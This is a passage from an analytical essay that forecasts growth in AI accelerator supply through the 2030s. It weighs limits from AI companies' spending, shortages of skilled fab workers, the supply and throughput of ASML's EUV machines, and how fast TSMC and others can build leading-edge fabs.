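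These plans change quickly. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported that OpenAI's projected spending to 2030 had increased, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a still higher figure. The brokerage Bernstein counted only the deals OpenAI had disclosed and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. That peak is weak evidence of a slowdown in the 2030s, since OpenAI has had little reason yet to sign contracts for those years. These figures also don't show that lead times are the cause, since spending would follow the same curve if the company were short of money.

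### Slower growth without a ceiling

Lead times limit how soon capacity can arrive, but not how much can eventually exist. If there were a fixed ceiling, such as a maximum number of EUV machines that ASML could ever make in a year, waiting longer would not help investors get past it. In Edelman and Ho's argument, investors can always pay for another tenfold increase if the last one earned enough, but it takes longer. If every step lengthens as in the third reading, the first tenfold increase after $15 billion takes 4.4 years, the second 7.3 and the third 10.2, so the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

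Lead times will keep lengthening only if each new scale brings an obstacle slower than the one before, and the last obstacle in Edelman and Ho's table is a new fab. A chipmaker that needs ten fabs can build several at once if it has the workers and machines. If nothing slower than a fab appears, lead times stop rising at about five years. On the same reading, growth in spending would then settle at about 1.3× a year, and growth in computing at about 1.7×. Edelman and Ho mention the time needed to train enough workers as one obstacle they may have missed. They also note that lead times could be shortened by construction robots, AI-designed projects or a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, among other things.

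The world's chip supply has probably already reached the last row of the table, where growth requires new fabs. The table ties that stage to one company investing $300 billion, but TSMC builds for all its customers together, and total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. TSMC is already building new fabs to meet that demand. For the industry as a whole, the longer wait should therefore hurt most in the years before about 2030, while existing lines are full and many of the new fabs aren't ready.

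Growth could recover after that if chipmakers start enough fabs in the meantime. It would keep tapering through the 2030s only if lead times rose well beyond five years or chipmakers waited for each round of fabs to pay off before starting the next.

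## The view that growth will flatten sharply

A third view is that growth in accelerator output will flatten from around 2030. One argument for this is that AI companies won't be able to keep multiplying their spending. A separate argument is that chipmakers won't find enough skilled people to build and run new fabs, however much money they have.

A shortage of money would look different from outside than a shortage of skilled people. If money ran short, accelerators would get cheaper and some production lines would stand idle, whereas a shortage of skilled people would keep accelerators scarce and expensive and delay the opening of new fabs.

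### From a spending limit to a date

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, turned a spending limit into a date. Vladimir Nesov writes about AI scaling on the online forum LessWrong. His calculation concerns the largest systems that AI companies build to train a model:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000–500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power. That is growth of 3.55× a year.
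2. Computing power per dollar, or price-performance, improves only about 1.4× a year, so most of the growth has to come from higher spending. The largest systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, an increase of 2.35× a year.
3. At that rate, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible, but that nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then.
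4. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance.

On these figures, growth drops from 3.55× to 1.4× a year soon after 2028. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The date of the slowdown doesn't depend much on the exact spending limit. Costs that grow 2.35× a year double about every ten months, so if investors were willing to pay twice as much as Nesov assumed, the slowdown would come only about ten months later. A limit ten times higher would delay it by less than three years.

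For the chip industry, total spending on accelerators matters more than the price of one training system. If that total stopped growing, output in H100e would still grow about 1.4× a year, or roughly fivefold between 2030 and 2035. Dean assumed that computing per unit of chip area rises about 1.35× a year, so nearly all of the growth would come from better chips, and chipmakers would need hardly any more wafers.

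Two replies to *Slowdown After 2028* questioned how deep the slowdown would be. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins might mostly disappear, making data centers 30–60% cheaper. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving would happen only once and would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. The other reply worked from production, expecting chip output to grow 1.3× a year and hardware to improve 1.2×, or 1.56× combined. Combining Nesov's price-performance figure with spending growth of 10% a year gives almost the same result.

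Price-performance could also improve more slowly. Chip designers pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stopped growing, their research budgets probably would too, and 1.4× might be optimistic.

Measured in power, the limit is about 10 gigawatts of computing for each leading AI company, after which spending stops multiplying. Nesov estimated in 2026, in a series of short posts called *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that one gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, so ten would cost $120 billion. He guessed that companies train the leading models of 2026 with about 300 megawatts and would train those of 2031 with 10 gigawatts. The computing used to train each model would rise about 200-fold over five years, or 2.9× a year. On these later numbers, any sharp break comes after 2031 instead of 2028.

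Nesov has also sketched a more gradual slowdown. By his rough estimate, the largest practical models grew tenfold in size between 2025 and 2026. He expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. Money is one reason for the slowdown, and another is that the size of a model depends on how much memory its hardware has.

OpenAI planned 30 gigawatts for 2030, which would cost about $360 billion a year at Nesov's price. It may never raise that much, but it is no longer obvious that spending would stop at 10 gigawatts.

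### How revenue has moved the limit

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has made a similar argument about spending, and he changed it as AI revenue grew. In 2025, he wrote in *The case for AGI by 2030* that investment in computing and research could not keep rising at current rates much beyond 2030. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people.)

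80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, gives the clearest version of the argument. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers that could, in 2028, train a model with 100 times as much computing as GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Training computing has grown about fourfold a year, which would put that increase around 2031, but companies would reach the limit of what they can spend before then.

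But according to the update, trillions of dollars may be affordable. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $100 billion a year by the fall of 2026. Their revenue had grown 3× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing 5.5× a year in 2026. If growth stayed in that range, revenue would pass $1 trillion in one to two years. Nesov predicted a slowdown only if AI fell short commercially, and so far revenue growth has been speeding up.

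80,000 Hours now considers chips a bigger problem than money. AI already takes about half of the most advanced production capacity, so its share can double only once more. 80,000 Hours also suggests that ASML might be able to support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.5× a year.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that chips have become scarcer than money. The US think tank CNAS (2026) judged that chip production was replacing electricity as the tightest limit on AI companies. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years, a fraction of what the large cloud companies were spending in 2026 alone.

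Over a longer period, though, the spending argument becomes very strong. If output keeps growing 2.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.4× a year, spending has to grow about 1.8× a year. AI capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, would then reach $10 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of today's world economy, and more than $30 trillion in 2032. Growth at the recent pace can't last far into the 2030s unless AI makes the world economy much larger or chips start improving much faster.

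That calculation shows that growth must slow, but not that it must slow suddenly. If AI companies pay for computing out of revenue, spending should slow gradually as revenue growth does. A sharp drop is more likely if companies have borrowed to spend far more than their revenue and lenders then lose confidence. Todd himself expects progress to slow gradually, with 2028 to 2032 as the decisive years.

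### Whether chipmakers will run short of skilled people

The argument about people doesn't depend on investors losing interest. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, presented at a 2025 workshop on AI governance, examined what could limit manufacturing over the following decade. They found that because of a shortage of skilled people, manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of computing in total by 2034. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

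An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, or about 3 × 10²² in a year of nonstop use. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ operations a year. To reach that total of 10³⁶ operations by the end of 2034, the stock would have to grow about fivefold every year for nine years, even if no chip ever stood idle or wore out.

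*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) supports the starting point. It puts the world's output of relevant chips at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 12.5 million H100e, since each Blackwell does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit computing as an H100. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, which implies a similar output of about 13 million that year.

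A ceiling of fivefold growth is far above anything the industry has managed recently. If output kept growing 2.5× a year, the total by the end of 2034 would be about 3 × 10³³ operations, less than 1/300 of the limit. The result would therefore hold even if supply kept compounding, so it doesn't support a sharp flattening. Negele and colleagues note that it mainly makes some scenarios in which AI transforms the economy very soon less likely, and they find a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible.

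A staff shortage could still slow growth long before it reached that ceiling. TSMC delayed mass production in Arizona to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, as Gordon reported in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (2023). According to *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (The Irish Times, 2024), only about 1,500 engineers and 1,000 technicians were joining the US chip industry each year, far fewer than it needed.

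Talent is also short outside the United States. In June 2026, TSMC's head said the company lacked talent more than anything else (AsiaOne, *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan*, 2026). Employers have reason to exaggerate such shortages, since complaining can help them get public money for training. But TSMC's delay in Arizona was costly for the company, so at least the shortage there was real.

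Higher pay can attract more people to the industry, but they still need time to gain experience. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies job-specific skill, not only formal education, as the bottleneck for many production jobs. Newcomers have to learn much of that skill inside a working fab, from people who already have it.

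The need for experienced engineers could limit growth. Suppose that half of the engineers in any fab must be experienced, and that newcomers take three years to become experienced. The industry could then double its engineers every three years, which is 26% growth a year. If each engineer supports the same number of wafers and computing per wafer improves 1.35× a year, computing output grows 1.7× a year. If newcomers need five years instead, the number of engineers grows 15% a year and computing output grows about 1.55×.

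In this example, a shortage of people caps growth at a steady rate, because each group of newcomers later helps train the next. Growth would fall much lower only if something else also went wrong, such as a wave of retirements or governments refusing visas to the engineers chipmakers send abroad to start new fabs.

### Whether AI could supply the missing skill

AI might do much of the work that chipmakers can't find people to do. It has improved fastest in coding and mathematics, but it also suits some of the work engineers do in fabs, such as searching sensor and test data for the causes of defects, planning production and designing experiments. Fabs also measure the result of every change, so AI systems would have clear feedback to learn from.

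But that feedback is slow, and much of the data is secret. AI is also less reliable at long, messy tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, in September 2026 leading models could complete tasks of over 16 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of a few hours with an 80% success rate. Mistakes in a fab can ruin expensive wafers or machines, so chipmakers will probably check AI's decisions for longer than software companies do.

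There is little sign yet that AI has solved the staffing problem. At a forum in September 2026, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, discussed AI tools but also described a "talent management gap" in the company's overseas expansion (Chen, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*, 2026). Better data analysis doesn't directly provide experienced managers for a new site.

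How much AI could help with each step depends on what takes the time there. The last column gives rough judgments of how much it could help if it can do office and engineering work but has no capable robots.

| Step | What takes the time | Possible gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Engineering decisions, simulation and checking | Large |
| Planning a fab | Design and scheduling, but also permits | Large, except for permits |
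| Constructing the building | Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and many jobs must follow one another | Small |
| Making and installing an EUV machine | Four to five months of assembly, or seven to nine including setup in the fab | Small |
| Raising yield | One to two years of trials, with each wafer in the fab for months | Medium |
| Testing equipment | Weeks or months of running, because some faults appear only with time | Small |
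| Training technicians | Eight to ten weeks for entry-level jobs, about two years for a full qualification | Medium |

The time AI could save in raising yield is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose the work takes four rounds of trials, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 16 months. If AI did the analysis instantly, the work would still take 12 months. If it also chose better experiments, so that only two rounds were needed, the work would take six. AI would therefore help more by avoiding trials than by analyzing them faster. Simulations can't yet replace the trials, because a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and some problems appear only in volume production.

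An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States guessed that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to about 17–18%. With computing per wafer rising 1.35× a year, total computing output would then grow just under 1.6× a year instead of 1.54×. The engineer expected humanoid robots to add little inside a fab, because machines already do almost everything there except maintenance and repair.

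This is a guess by someone with relevant experience, and it covers only the first two or three years after such an AI appears. It is weaker evidence about the mid-2030s, because by then AI might have helped ASML's suppliers build new factories, and robots might be doing construction work. The engineer's main reason for pessimism is the slow supply of EUV machines, which more factories could eventually speed up.

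Past construction times suggest that some delays in building fabs are organizational rather than physical. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a sample of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Permits, labor and management may explain part of the regional difference, and AI could help with some of these. But even the fastest region took 1.6 years, and most of the fabs were simpler than today's.

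Faster expansion also costs more, and *GATE* assumes that this extra cost rises much more steeply for computing than for ordinary equipment. With the exponents it uses, doubling the pace multiplies the extra cost by 8 to 32 for computing, compared with 4 for ordinary equipment. These exponents are an informed assumption based on the complexity of the supply chain, not a measurement.

Building each fab faster would raise growth only temporarily. Suppose AI cut the lead time of a new fab from four years to two years and eight months. With wafer capacity growing 15% a year, the industry would get 16 months ahead of schedule, which would give it about 20% more capacity than otherwise. After that, capacity would grow 15% a year again unless chipmakers also started more fabs. AI could contribute more by letting the same experienced staff run several projects at once, if enough machines were available.

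Chip design may offer the largest gain, since it is mostly thinking and simulation. If AI let designers make two years of progress in one, computing per wafer would grow 1.8× a year instead of 1.35×. With wafer capacity still growing 14% a year, output would grow about 2.1× a year. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which need physical trials. At double the pace, the 50-fold improvement that Epoch AI considers possible would also run out in under seven years.

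Even a finished design takes time to reach mass production. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* lists ways to shorten that time for chips made on existing processes. Doing so would strengthen a feedback loop in which better chips help AI companies develop better AI sooner, and that AI can help design the next chips, but it wouldn't increase the number of wafers chipmakers can produce.

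Timing limits how much AI can help expand capacity in the first years after 2030. Chipmakers have to approve most of the fabs needed for 2031 by 2028, so they will rely largely on the AI of the next few years to plan and staff them. Fabs for 2035 could benefit from much better AI.

Shortages of money and of engineers are also unlikely to severely limit growth at the same time. AI companies will run short of money if AI proves less useful than investors hope, but chipmakers would then need fewer new fabs and fewer engineers. If AI earns trillions of dollars, it can probably also do much of the engineering work that chipmakers now struggle to staff. The tightest remaining limits would then be physical, above all the supply of machines.

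## How fast the supply of EUV lithography machines can grow

EUV machines are probably the hardest equipment for a leading-edge fab to get more of. Only ASML makes them, and chipmakers can't do without them unless they go back to older, less efficient processes. Patel expected EUV machines to become the tightest limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine can print finer patterns with light of a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Fabs still use DUV for most layers of a chip and save EUV for the layers with the finest patterns. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum.

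An EUV machine's light source releases tens of thousands of tiny tin droplets a second and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Mirrors then carry the light to the photomask and on to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. A more powerful source therefore makes the machine faster.

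The photomask and the wafer sit on separate stages that sweep in opposite directions while the light prints an area of 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts so the machine can print the next area. Covering a whole wafer takes dozens of these sweeps, which together count as one EUV pass. Patel says that the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer must line up with earlier ones to within about 3 nm.

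### Why output is hard to raise

ASML assembles the machine from four main parts. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source. The stage for the photomask comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and the mirrors come from Europe. Each part has its own supply chain, and Patel puts the total number of suppliers at more than ten thousand.

The mirrors may be the hardest part to make in larger numbers. The German firm Zeiss builds them from many very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and a small defect or a slight error in the curve makes a mirror useless. Patel recalled that each machine has about 18 mirrors. Sixty machines a year would then need about 1,100, and 110 machines about 2,000. At those volumes, making them is closer to a craft than mass production. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new staff need long training.

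Zeiss also needs to know well ahead how much to make. In 2025, ASML told it to prepare for far fewer immersion machines (the most advanced DUV type) than customers ended up wanting. As a result, shipments of those machines were low in the first half of 2026 and ASML had to catch up in the second, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors. The wrong forecast delayed ASML by about half a year, even though immersion machines are much simpler than EUV machines.

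After building an EUV machine in the Netherlands, ASML tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planeloads, then rebuilds and tests it again. The rebuilding and testing keep ASML's specialists at the customer's site for months, so to supply more machines, ASML has to add installation teams as well as factory workers.

Caution about demand was one reason EUV supply did not grow faster. In March 2026, Patel said that neither ASML nor Zeiss had really tried to expand as fast as it could, but that changed within months.

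### Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts

Patel worked out how many gigawatts of AI chips the world's EUV machines could support in 2030. He used Rubin, the generation that Nvidia was due to release in late 2026:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.
2. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, and about 20 of them use EUV. The 3 nm wafers alone therefore need 1.1 million EUV passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
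3. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which is about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounded to 3.5.
5. The world had 250–300 EUV machines in early 2026. With 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a rise to 100 a year by 2030, it would have about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could support 200 gigawatts a year.

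By the same arithmetic, making the roughly 28 gigawatts of AI chips the world was adding in 2026 took about 100 EUV machines, a third of those installed. EUV machines were therefore not yet limiting AI chip production, although making chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers took many of the rest.

Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts fits 2031 better than 2030, because it counts every machine delivered by the end of 2030, and a machine that arrives in the autumn makes few chips that year. Only about 600 machines would be in place at the start of 2030, enough for about 170 gigawatts.

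The estimate also depends on memory more than the focus on TSMC suggests. Of the 900,000 EUV passes not used for 3 nm wafers, few go to 5 nm wafers, so most must go to DRAM, at about five passes per wafer. Memory makers are raising the number of passes per wafer. If it reached eight, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million passes, and the same machines would support a fifth fewer gigawatts.

Memory makers already compete with TSMC for machines. In the second quarter of 2026, logic accounted for 51% of ASML's machine sales and memory for 49%, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML expected its sales to memory makers to grow by over 75% that year, compared with over 25% for advanced logic.

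### Why fabs don't reach the rated speed

The calculation's weakest assumption is that each machine processes 75 wafers an hour. ASML's newest low-NA machines are rated at up to 230. At that speed and 90% uptime, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could support more than 600 gigawatts a year.

The gap exists partly because the fleet includes many older machines with lower ratings. ASML also rates its machines at a fixed and fairly small dose of light. Chipmakers often use a larger dose, which takes longer, because too little light causes random defects in the finest patterns. Fabs also use machine time for test wafers and for developing new processes, and machines sometimes wait for wafers from the previous step.

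Together these can account for the whole difference. Suppose the average machine is rated at 160 wafers an hour, larger doses cut that by a third, and 30% of its running time goes to tests, development and waiting. It then processes 75 production wafers an hour. These inputs are illustrative, but none is extreme.

TSMC's production provides a rough check on these speeds. In late 2025 it was shipping wafers of its 3 nm generation at a rate of about 1.6 million a year, which at 20 passes each is 32 million passes. Epoch AI's figures from 2024 imply capacity for about 1.4 million wafers a year of the 5 nm generation, which at about 14 passes each adds 20 million. TSMC would need about 88 machines for both generations at Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour, but only 29, about a tenth of the world's machines, at the rated speed of 230. TSMC is the largest owner of EUV machines, so 29 seems far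 too low, even though it also uses some for 2 nm chips and development. Patel's figure is therefore probably much closer to practice than the rated speed.

Uncertainty about the machines' productivity affects how many gigawatts they can support more than how fast that number grows. If every machine is 30% more productive than Patel assumed, the figures for 2026 and 2035 rise by the same proportion. Fabs could still get a third more capacity without new machines by raising the average from 75 to 100 wafers an hour.

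### ASML's expansion plans

ASML raised its plans several times in 2026, and by October they exceeded the forecast in Patel's interview. The table shows machines shipped per year, and ASML's figures cover only low-NA machines.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | About 70 | 80 | – | A little over 100 |
| ASML, April | 60 | 80 | – | – |
| ASML, July | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study | – |
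| ASML, October | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study | – |

The April plan for 60 machines was 25% above the 2025 level, according to RTÉ (2026), which implies that ASML shipped about 48 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. With both increases, shipments would reach about 100 in 2028, more than double the 2025 level. Patel had thought that ASML would only just pass 100 by 2030, "even under very aggressive supply chain expansion".

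In October, ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were interested in placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company was looking for ways to extend capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

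ASML has not committed to making 110 machines in 2028. In July, it had a significant number of orders for that year, but not enough for that many machines. It was preparing for the increase anyway because of what customers had said about their plans, and could drop it if demand weakened in 2027.

Fouquet told investors that both increases would come from better use of ASML's existing cleanrooms, according to StatementDog. The limit that Patel described was therefore partly a matter of planning, and ASML could raise it quickly once it believed the demand was real. But existing cleanrooms can add only so much output, so going well beyond 110 in the 2030s will probably require new buildings at both ASML and its suppliers.

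In September 2026, ASML began one such expansion, a second industrial campus in Eindhoven. ASML (2026) expects to complete the first phase, which will hold at least 3,000 employees, in 2029. Most of them will move from other sites, so the campus won't immediately add 3,000 people's worth of output. The moves will free space at those sites, though, and ASML plans to use it to build modules in a "flow factory" modeled on car and aircraft production. The campus could eventually hold up to 20,000 workplaces, which suggests that ASML is preparing for much more growth in the 2030s, and Zeiss would have to grow with it.

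ASML should have enough money to expand, since it spent about €1.1 billion buying back its own shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone. It may also become less restrained about prices than Patel described. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on the July call that the shortage gave ASML more flexibility on pricing than before, though higher prices would take time to show because customers order so far ahead. Higher prices would give ASML and its suppliers more reason to build capacity that might later stand idle.

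### The installed base up to 2035

Fabs keep using EUV machines for many years, so their capacity depends on the whole installed base, not just one year's shipments. The installed base was about 275 machines in early 2026, and shipments of 65, 85 and 110 in 2026, 2027 and 2028 would bring it to about 535 by the end of 2028. If ASML then ships 110 a year in 2029 and 2030, the total will be about 750 at the end of 2030. If shipments instead grow 30% in each of those years, it will be about 860.

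On the lower path, the installed base of EUV machines grows by about 25% a year through 2028, 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, faster than the 15% a year that Dean assumed for leading-edge wafers. Until 2030, EUV machines should therefore allow somewhat faster growth in wafers than he expected, if chipmakers have fabs to put them in.

After 2030, much depends on whether ASML keeps expanding. The table starts from 750 machines and assumes that none are retired and that their speed doesn't change. The last column also assumes that AI's share of EUV capacity has stopped rising and that computing power per wafer still improves 1.35× a year.

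| Shipments after 2030 | Shipped in 2035 | Installed at end of 2035 | Growth of installed base in 2031 | Growth of installed base in 2035 | Growth in AI computing output in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 110 a year | 110 | 1,300 | 15% | 9% | 1.5× |
| Growing 10% a year | 177 | 1,490 | 16% | 13.5% | 1.5× |
| Growing 30% a year | 408 | 2,040 | 19% | 25% | 1.7× |

If shipments stay flat, the growth rate of the installed base keeps falling toward zero, as it does for a stock of accelerators. If shipments grow steadily, the base's growth rate approaches that of shipments, falling toward it in the 10% case and rising toward it in the 30% case.

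It would be surprising if shipments stayed flat while customers were short of machines, because ASML and Zeiss would have had years to build capacity and train staff. Flat shipments are more plausible if demand weakens. At the other extreme, growth of 30% a year would mean making 408 machines in 2035, more than eight times as many as in 2025, and over 7,000 mirrors for them. ASML's record gives little support for such sustained growth. Its EUV shipments grew about 9% a year between 2020 and 2025, from 31 machines to about 48, although customers wanted far fewer then than they do now.

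If demand holds, annual growth of 10% to 30% in EUV machine shipments looks most plausible. At 20%, ASML would ship about 270 machines in 2035, and the installed base would grow 19% that year. AI computing output would grow 1.6×.

None of these cases comes close to the 85% yearly growth in wafers that the compounding view requires. In 2031 alone, that growth would mean adding about 640 EUV machines to the 750 already installed, and 640 is nearly six times ASML's planned output for 2028. Higher prices can't produce that many in time, because ASML would have to start building factories and hiring staff several years earlier.

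Under the projection, AI computing output could still grow about 1.5× a year in the early 2030s even if ASML stopped expanding after 2028. Growth would fall much lower only if chips also improved more slowly, customers stopped buying or something other than EUV machines ran short.

### Faster machines, high-NA and retirements

The number of wafers that the machines can support depends on more than their number:

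growth in wafers = growth in machines × growth in speed ÷ growth in EUV passes per wafer

EUV machines have been getting faster for years. Patel noted that their capability has more than doubled while their price has risen from $150 million toward $400 million, and that the power of their light source is due to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts. He left these gains out of his estimate for simplicity. Doubling the power won't double the speed, because the machine also spends time moving the wafer between exposures.

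ASML plans to ship 30% more EUV machines in 2027 than in 2026. Because it is dropping an older model, the 2027 machines will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 ones. The average new machine will therefore be about 12% more productive, though a model change doesn't happen every year. World capacity grows more slowly than either the 30% or the 45%, since most machines are already installed.

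Chipmakers can also speed up the machines they already have. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its low-NA machines and plans more for 2027 and 2028. Many are mainly software, so a fab loses little production time installing them (ASML, 2026). Demand is strong because customers lack space for new machines. ASML expected combined sales of upgrades and service to grow by more than 30% in 2026.

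Logic and DRAM makers use more EUV passes per wafer with each new generation, partly because one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes. This simplifies production but uses up some of the capacity that faster machines provide.

The next table shows how these effects would change wafer growth in 2035. The rates are assumptions chosen to show the size of each effect.

| Change to the projection | Shipments flat | Growing 10% | Growing 30% |
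|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 13.5% | 25% |
| Machines get 5% faster every year | 15% | 19% | 31% |
| Machines get 5% faster, and each wafer needs 3% more passes every year | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Chipmakers retire 20 machines a year from 2031 | 8% | 13% | 25% |

Retirements matter least. Machines from 2020, when EUV entered mass production, will be 15 years old in 2035, and chipmakers may well retire some of them. But those are the slowest in the fleet, so retiring them would cut capacity by a smaller percentage than it cuts the number of machines. Chipmakers also have good reason to upgrade old machines and keep them running while EUV machines are scarce.

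High-NA machines could reduce the number of passes because their optics gather light over a wider angle and print finer patterns. One high-NA pass can do the work of two or three low-NA passes. Suppose a wafer needs 20 low-NA passes, of which eight print four very fine layers in two passes each. Printing those four layers in one high-NA pass each would cut the total to 16. If high-NA machines worked as fast as low-NA ones, and ASML built one fewer low-NA machine for each high-NA machine, the same number of machines could process 25% more wafers. Spread over five years, that would add about five percentage points to yearly growth in wafer capacity, but it would not raise growth after that.

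However, high-NA machines are not well suited to making accelerators. They print only half the usual area at a time, and the largest accelerator dies nearly fill the full area, so designers would have to join two exposures within one die or split the chip into smaller dies.

Chipmakers are only starting to use high-NA EUV machines. Intel now uses them for certain layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors, with yields that match those of low-NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026 included only one high-NA machine. On ASML's July call, an analyst pointed out that TSMC, the most important chipmaker for accelerators, has called the machines too expensive. ASML replied that high-NA will become cheaper than repeated low-NA passes once the machines are as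 mature as low-NA ones. That may happen in time for the 2030s, but ASML sells the machines and so has an interest in predicting it.

A second supplier would change the projection more than any of this. Patel thought China might have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade. A few early machines would add little to world capacity, but if China made them in volume, they could matter by 2035, at least for chips made there.

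### Whether other machines will run short first

Between EUV passes, other machines deposit, etch, clean and measure layers. A shortage of any of these machines could stop a fab from using its EUV capacity.

Immersion machines are one possible bottleneck, since most of the roughly 50 non-EUV layers on a 3 nm wafer need some kind of DUV machine. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, about the same as in 2025, while low-NA EUV shipments rose by about a third. It plans to increase shipments of both types by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. The pause in 2026 came from a low forecast that ASML gave Zeiss and was able to correct within the year. Fabs also own many older immersion machines, and Nikon also makes immersion machines, so a long shortage seems less likely than for EUV.

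Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make most deposition and etching machines. Those markets have more than one strong supplier, and the machines don't depend on anything as hard to make as Zeiss's EUV mirrors. Some narrower markets look riskier. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before an EUV pass and develop the pattern afterward, and the Japanese firm Lasertec has dominated the machines that inspect photomasks with EUV light. If ASML doubled its output again, these firms could probably expand more easily than Zeiss, but there is much less evidence about how fast they could grow than there is for ASML.

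In 2026, cleanroom space was scarcer than EUV machines. Fouquet told investors that customers wanted more capacity from their existing fabs as quickly as possible, and an analyst on the call expected more cleanroom space to become available only in 2027 and 2028. Until chipmakers finish those cleanrooms, faster deliveries from ASML would do little to increase the supply of AI chips.

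## How fast TSMC, Samsung and Intel can add leading-edge fabs

Chipmakers mostly have to build new fabs to get more cleanroom space. TSMC is building more leading-edge capacity than anyone else, and its plans are fairly detailed up to 2028. After that, they consist mainly of land, intentions and a few early construction sites.

### From bare land to finished chips

A chipmaker first needs a site with enough power and water, and permits to build on it. Waiting for permits can hold up everything else, and TSMC started building its third Arizona fab within hours of receiving one, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

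Contractors then build the shell and fit out the cleanroom with air filters and pipes for very pure water, gases and chemicals. Next, specialists install and connect the machines, and engineers run test wafers until the whole line works reliably. Customers also have to qualify their chip designs on the new line. AMD has done this for one generation of server processors in Arizona, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

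A fab can start volume production before it reaches full capacity. At that point, engineers are still raising the yield, and more machines are usually still arriving. TSMC builds its largest fabs in phases, each with its own cleanroom, and news reports often count each phase as a separate fab. One new 3 nm phase in Tainan, Taiwan, will make 25,000 wafers per month at full capacity, according to the newsletter Global Semi Research.

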